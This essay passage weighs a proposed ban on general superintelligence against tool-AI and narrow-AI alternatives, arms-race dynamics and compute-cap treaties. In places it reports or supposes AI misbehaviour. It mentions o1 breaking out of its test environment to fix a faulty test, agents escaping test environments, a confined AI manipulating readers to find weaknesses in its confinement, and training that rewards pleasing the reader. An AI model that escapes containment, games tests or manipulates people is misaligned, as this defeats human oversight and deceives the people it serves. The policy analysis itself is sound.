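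The best recent evidence for general systems comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude is a general model, and no system built only for mathematics had proved the conjecture.

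General models are also getting better at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% on a high-effort setting. Narrow tools could help a person finish the same projects faster, but the person would still have to do the work.

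These results show the value of general AI, but not of general superintelligence. A model that does worse than professionals on more than half of freelance projects is not better than all humans in all domains. A ban on only general superintelligence would leave today's models in use. But Yampolskiy also wants developers to stop training models on all the data they can gather, which would probably end further development of the kind of models that produced these results.

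He accepts part of this loss. He told The Great Simplification that a world in which machines do all the work would be one of the best outcomes, but he doubts that people can have it and keep control. With narrow AI, they would instead have tools that make them more productive. The fourth premise is therefore much weaker for labour than for medicine.

### Whether medicine needs superintelligence

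Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, disputes AI companies' frequent claim that superintelligence will cure cancer. In *AI vs Cancer* (2026), she argues that slow trials, bad incentives and a shortage of good data hold medicine back, and that more intelligence would not remove these obstacles.

In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky said that by some estimates medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, yet the number of new treatments approved has stayed flat. More than 90% of treatments that work in mice fail in people. Researchers could test COVID vaccines quickly because symptoms appear within about ten days of exposure, but most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years. Companies abandon promising antibiotics because doctors would save them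 for emergencies, which would keep sales too low.

She attributes AlphaFold's success to data as much as to AI. Scientists around the world had spent decades filling a shared database with the sequences and structures of proteins, so DeepMind had the right examples to train on. No comparable record exists of how cancers develop in patients.

Javorsky works for an institute that campaigns against superintelligence, but researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. Trey Ideker, who leads a US government-funded cancer research programme, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could "absolutely" make a massive dent in cancer within eight years, but AI alone would not solve it.

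Slow trials hold back narrow AI too, as the timetable for rentosertib shows. Javorsky's argument is therefore a reason to expect less from superintelligence, but not a reason to expect quick cures from narrow systems. A superintelligence might also get around some of the obstacles, for example by finding a blood marker that shows within months whether a treatment is working. Javorsky wants researchers to build specialised AI tools to find such markers. If those tools work, medicine would lose less from a ban on superintelligence.

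She accepts that more capable AI leads more directly to progress in mathematics and physics, because researchers in those fields know the basic rules. Alpöge's proof fits this pattern, since a computer could check every step and nobody had to recruit patients or wait for cells to grow.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, said in a debate with Liron Shapira (*Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*) that a beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself. He expects people to develop advanced bioweapons and other destructive technology while "warlike people" run major countries. A narrow AI that predicts how proteins fold can't stop a war, though it might help scientists make a vaccine.

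His argument depends on whether catastrophe is less likely if people build superintelligence than if they don't. Shapira suggested that an 80% chance of catastrophe without AI might justify a desperate gamble, while a 10% chance would be a reason for caution. Goertzel replied that he didn't know how to estimate that chance believably.

He also assumes that developers can give a superintelligence lasting compassionate values. He told Shapira that he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate, well-designed system would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself. He had no such argument that a system with bad values would become good.

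Goertzel and Yampolskiy therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence, and less about what narrow AI can do. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can, a ban would not deprive people of the protection Goertzel hopes for, because they could never have had it. If Goertzel is right, people would give up a great deal under a ban. But even a safe superintelligence would leave people relying on its compassion instead of their own power to stop it, and Yampolskiy would still count that as a loss of control.

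## How the proposal compares with others, and whether a ban could hold

Several other people have proposed alternatives to a general superintelligent agent. Yampolskiy would limit the range of subjects a system can handle, while the others would limit its power to act, its goals, or the number of dangerous properties it combines.

### Five other plans

Holden Karnofsky proposed an early plan in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a review he wrote while helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. He divided a program's work into two steps. The program first calculates which action would best achieve some aim, given its data. A tool, such as Google Maps, then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could run even an AGI in this "tool mode" by leaving out the instruction to act. He was nearly as pessimistic as Yampolskiy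 about building a superintelligent agent instead. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the design of a "friendly" one, he put the chance of disaster above 90%.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes keeping every ability but spreading them over many services, each with a bounded task. A superhuman translator might need to know history, psychology and chemistry, but its task ends once it has translated the text, so it doesn't need long-term plans. Yampolskiy would instead limit what a system learns. Drexler would also let AI services do AI research, which he expects to speed up progress greatly. He considers such recursive improvement safe if people carefully manage what they release, whereas Yampolskiy expects it to lead to a system nobody can control.

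Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded the nonprofit LawZero, wants to remove hidden goals from AI. Today's language models learn to predict what a person would write next. His "Scientist AI" would instead estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would label most text as something a person said, and a smaller part, such as proofs and measurements, as fact. Even if many people write that the Earth is flat, the model should give that claim a low probability. The resulting predictor would have no preferences about what happens in the world.

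When Bengio and his colleagues presented the idea in 2025, its main attraction was that it was not an agent. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he could now build an agent from the predictor. The system would estimate how likely each action was to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose on that basis. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) gives mathematical guarantees against goals that arise within the predictor itself, but acknowledges that people could still use the predictor as part of an agent.

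In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in a single system. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and a protein model is highly capable but neither autonomous nor general. Aguirre would regulate systems more strictly as they combine more of these properties, and cap the computing power that anyone can use.

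Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, described a "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He favours superhuman systems with limited autonomy for particular fields, such as medical diagnosis. This is close to what Yampolskiy wants built, but it is one company's plan for its own products. Suleyman's examples also include a personal AI companion, which would need to know about far more than one field.

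| Plan | What it bars | What it allows | What should keep that safe | Whether the bar is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | General superintelligence | Systems for single problems | A narrow domain and a human user | Yes, unless someone shows that control is possible |
| Karnofsky | Advanced AI that carries out its own plans | General AI that advises | A person decides whether to act | No, because tools could help people design a safer agent |
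| Drexler | Nothing outright, though he sees no need for self-transforming agents | Services for every task, including agents with bounded tasks | Bounded tasks, testing and human guidance | There is no formal bar |
| Bengio | Hidden goals in the predictor | A general predictor and agents built from it | Training for honesty | The design rule has no end date, but it permits agents |
| Aguirre | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Systems without all three | Regulation, legal liability and computing caps | No, countries could agree to lift it |
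| Suleyman | Unbounded, highly autonomous systems at Microsoft | Mainly specialised superhuman systems | Limits that the company sets | No, the company can change its policy |

The plans differ most clearly over a model that answers questions on any subject better than any expert but takes no actions. Karnofsky proposed almost exactly such a model, and Bengio's predictor would be one. Drexler would allow it as an advisory service, and Aguirre would allow it under strict rules if it stayed below his computing cap. Suleyman prefers specialised systems but doesn't rule it out.

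Yampolskiy would ban general superintelligence even if it were confined. He told The Great Simplification that when people read a confined AI's output, they give it a way to manipulate them and to find weaknesses in its confinement. Karnofsky argues that a tool has no reason to trick anyone, because it doesn't want anything. Their disagreement depends largely on whether a very capable system can answer questions without having goals.

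### Whether tools would stay tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky was reviewing, replied in 2012 that a tool only sounds simple when described in English. To show someone the best plan, a program has to model that person and choose among possible explanations. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program favours answers that turn out to be accurate. It could tell the patient that death is certain and close. If the patient despairs and refuses treatment, the prediction comes true at no cost, and the program has done harm just by answering. Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might still be the best design, but said building one would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

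His example depends on a program that chooses answers for their effect on the reader. Drexler argues that developers can avoid this by training an adviser to find plans that would work if the client followed them, without also training it to get the client to agree. Bengio's training method has a similar aim. But as he told Wiblin, companies now train models to give answers that people rate highly, which rewards pleasing the reader. Removing the ability to act from today's general models therefore doesn't by itself make them safe tools.

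Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argues that people will turn tools into agents even if tools are safer, partly because a human slows the process. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed. The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

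Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to just answer questions, so it can match the tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

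The tool itself might also recommend being turned into an agent. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a system asked for the best plan should consider every resource its owner has, and the most useful of these may be the system itself. The best plan could then be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

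These arguments are strongest against plans that rely on companies choosing tools voluntarily. Gwern accepts that regulation could slow the move to agents, and a government that bans them has already decided to give up some performance for safety. Bengio has changed his own plan under this pressure, telling Wiblin that the world is demanding agents, so a system that only predicts would not be enough.

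Yampolskiy's proposal is less exposed to commercial pressure, because he mainly uses a system's domain to decide whether to ban it, and he would allow some narrow agents. But the same pressure would push companies to connect their narrow systems and remove the people between them.

### When narrow systems add up to a general one

Yampolskiy recommended Drexler's approach in 2020 while conceding that a collection of narrow systems might act as an AGI. He hoped the approach would preserve at least one important job for people, as "general thinkers".

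Enough narrow systems, coordinated by a program, could together become the general superintelligence that Yampolskiy wants to ban. A laboratory might use one system to search papers for a disease's cause, another to predict the shape of the protein involved, a third to design a drug and a fourth to run the tests, while a scientist reads each result and decides what to do next. If the laboratory replaces the scientist with a program, the combined system can pursue a goal across several fields, even though each of the four systems is still narrow.

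Drexler intends his proposed set of AI services to provide general ability. He argues that the set need not behave like one agent with one goal, and that developers can make collusion among the services difficult. But he warns that the services could help someone build a dangerous general agent, and says researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

A ban applied to one model at a time would not cover the automated laboratory. Regulators could instead restrict any program that coordinates systems across many fields, while still allowing people to coordinate them. This would protect the job that Yampolskiy wanted to preserve, but the delay that Gwern describes would remain. Companies would have a strong incentive to give the program a little more of the scientist's work each year.

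The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *The Problem* (2024) that superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and the wrong ones, and that only an aggressive policy response can prevent catastrophe. MIRI therefore agrees with Yampolskiy that drastic action is needed, but its case doesn't depend on tools being a good substitute for superintelligence. Rob Bensinger's summary rejecting "tools, not agents", which appears in Yampolskiy's paper, is not MIRI's official position.

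### The race between companies and countries

Bensinger's summary also calls cooperation "abysmal", but Yampolskiy's fifth premise needs cooperation to be possible. He told The Great Simplification that not building something is easy, but in the same interview he explained that it is hard for any one company, because if a lab stops alone, others replace it and the work continues. He therefore wants the US and China to press all the leading labs to stop together. He thinks only those two countries can currently train such systems, which at least keeps the number of parties small.

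This leaves the governments in the same position as the labs, since each government may fear that the other will go ahead. Yampolskiy replies that leaders who want to keep power, whether the Chinese Communist Party or President Trump, should not build something that would take it from them.

The reply works well for a leader who is certain that nobody can control a superintelligence, because such a leader never gains by building one. If the rival builds one, everyone loses control, and building another doesn't help. If the rival holds back, building one causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

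But suppose the leader thinks whoever builds superintelligence first has a 30% chance of keeping control of it, and expects the rival to build it anyway. Disaster is then 70% likely whoever wins, but winning would give the leader a 30% chance of holding power instead of a 30% chance of living under the rival's. That gives the leader a reason to race, even though disaster is the most likely result, so Yampolskiy's reply persuades only people who are almost certain that superintelligence can't be controlled.

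Progress in safety research could make the race worse. Bengio told Wiblin that he now considers a dictatorship built with AI probably more likely than accidental loss of control, because he sees a way to prevent the latter. If he is right that it can be prevented, superintelligence would be worth racing to build. He wants a coalition of countries, initially democracies, to develop advanced AI together and promise not to use it to dominate others.

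Drexler offers leaders a different reason for restraint. Fast reactions matter in a battle or a financial market, so commanders and traders may let machines make split-second decisions. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but are slower, so people have time to evaluate an AI's advice before following it. A government could therefore get much of the benefit of AI without giving up the final say. But this argument wouldn't stop a government from wanting the most capable AI adviser possible, and Yampolskiy would ban that too.

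Yampolskiy sees some encouraging signs. He told The Great Simplification that the US government had banned a few models, that perhaps 1,200 workers at leading labs had asked the government to help them slow down, and that he thought at least two labs had paused their most advanced research for a couple of weeks. Chinese academics also meet Western ones to discuss the risks, which he takes to mean that the Communist Party has approved the talks. These events show that governments and labs will accept some limits, but a two-week pause does a company little harm and is almost no evidence of whether it would stop for good.

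### What a ban would have to define and measure

Countries that agreed to ban superintelligence would need to define it, detect it before anyone finished building it, and catch anyone who cheated. The Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a conditional ban, leaves these details to governments. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

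A ban on superintelligence is clear enough for a public appeal but difficult to enforce. A company could claim that its system wasn't superintelligent because it was worse than people at one important task. Regulators also couldn't test the system until it existed, and Yampolskiy thinks it might escape during the tests.

The EU's AI Act defines "general" more broadly, covering models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Regulators can use this definition to separate a chess program from a chatbot. But it includes many models that people already use, so a ban based on it would go well beyond superintelligence.

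A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies mainly on limiting computing power. Countries that joined would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor smaller runs down to 10^22, and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The chip threshold helps enforce the ban because 16 H100s, each performing roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, would take about five years to reach 10^24.

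Computing power is useful to regulators because they can measure it before training starts, and large data centres are hard to hide. But it is a poor measure of generality. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train. A strict limit would therefore forbid the kind of system Yampolskiy wants, unless regulators made an exception. They would then have to judge which models were narrow, which is the problem the limit was supposed to avoid. There is also no obvious place to set the limit. Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 operations, about a thousand times what ESM3 took.

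Any fixed limit on computation also weakens as methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, after ten years a run of 10^24 operations will achieve what one of 10^27 achieves today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods. Scher and colleagues propose restricting some research. That research would be much harder to police than data centres because a few people can do it on ordinary computers.

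Inspectors would also have to prevent the first serious violation. Yampolskiy reproduces an argument that nobody can guarantee control over every advanced AI, because someone could remove the safeguards from a safe system and spread copies that nobody can recall. He uses it against the hope of safe superintelligence, but it also applies to a ban. If inspectors discovered a secret training run only after the developer had released the model, they would be too late to stop copies from spreading.

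Current US policy is far from a ban on general superintelligence. Under the voluntary accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The accord doesn't require them to stop building anything.

### The case that no ban is needed

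In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as a potential superintelligence, a concept they call "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people remained in charge. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people have to learn to use them. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies, and that controlling it will make up a growing share of human work.

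AI's rapid progress in mathematics during 2026 doesn't refute "AI as Normal Technology", because Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method and adopting it across an economy. The agents that escaped from test environments that year are a bigger problem, since "AI as Normal Technology" describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that engineers learn from accidents, but this assumes that the accidents remain small enough to recover from, which Yampolskiy doubts.

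Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society more resilient to many kinds of failure. How much harm a mistaken ban would do depends on how governments write it. If nobody can build a superintelligence, a law that forbids only superintelligence would stop very little. A limit on computing power would still block useful models, including some narrow ones, and give governments lasting control over who may use large computers.
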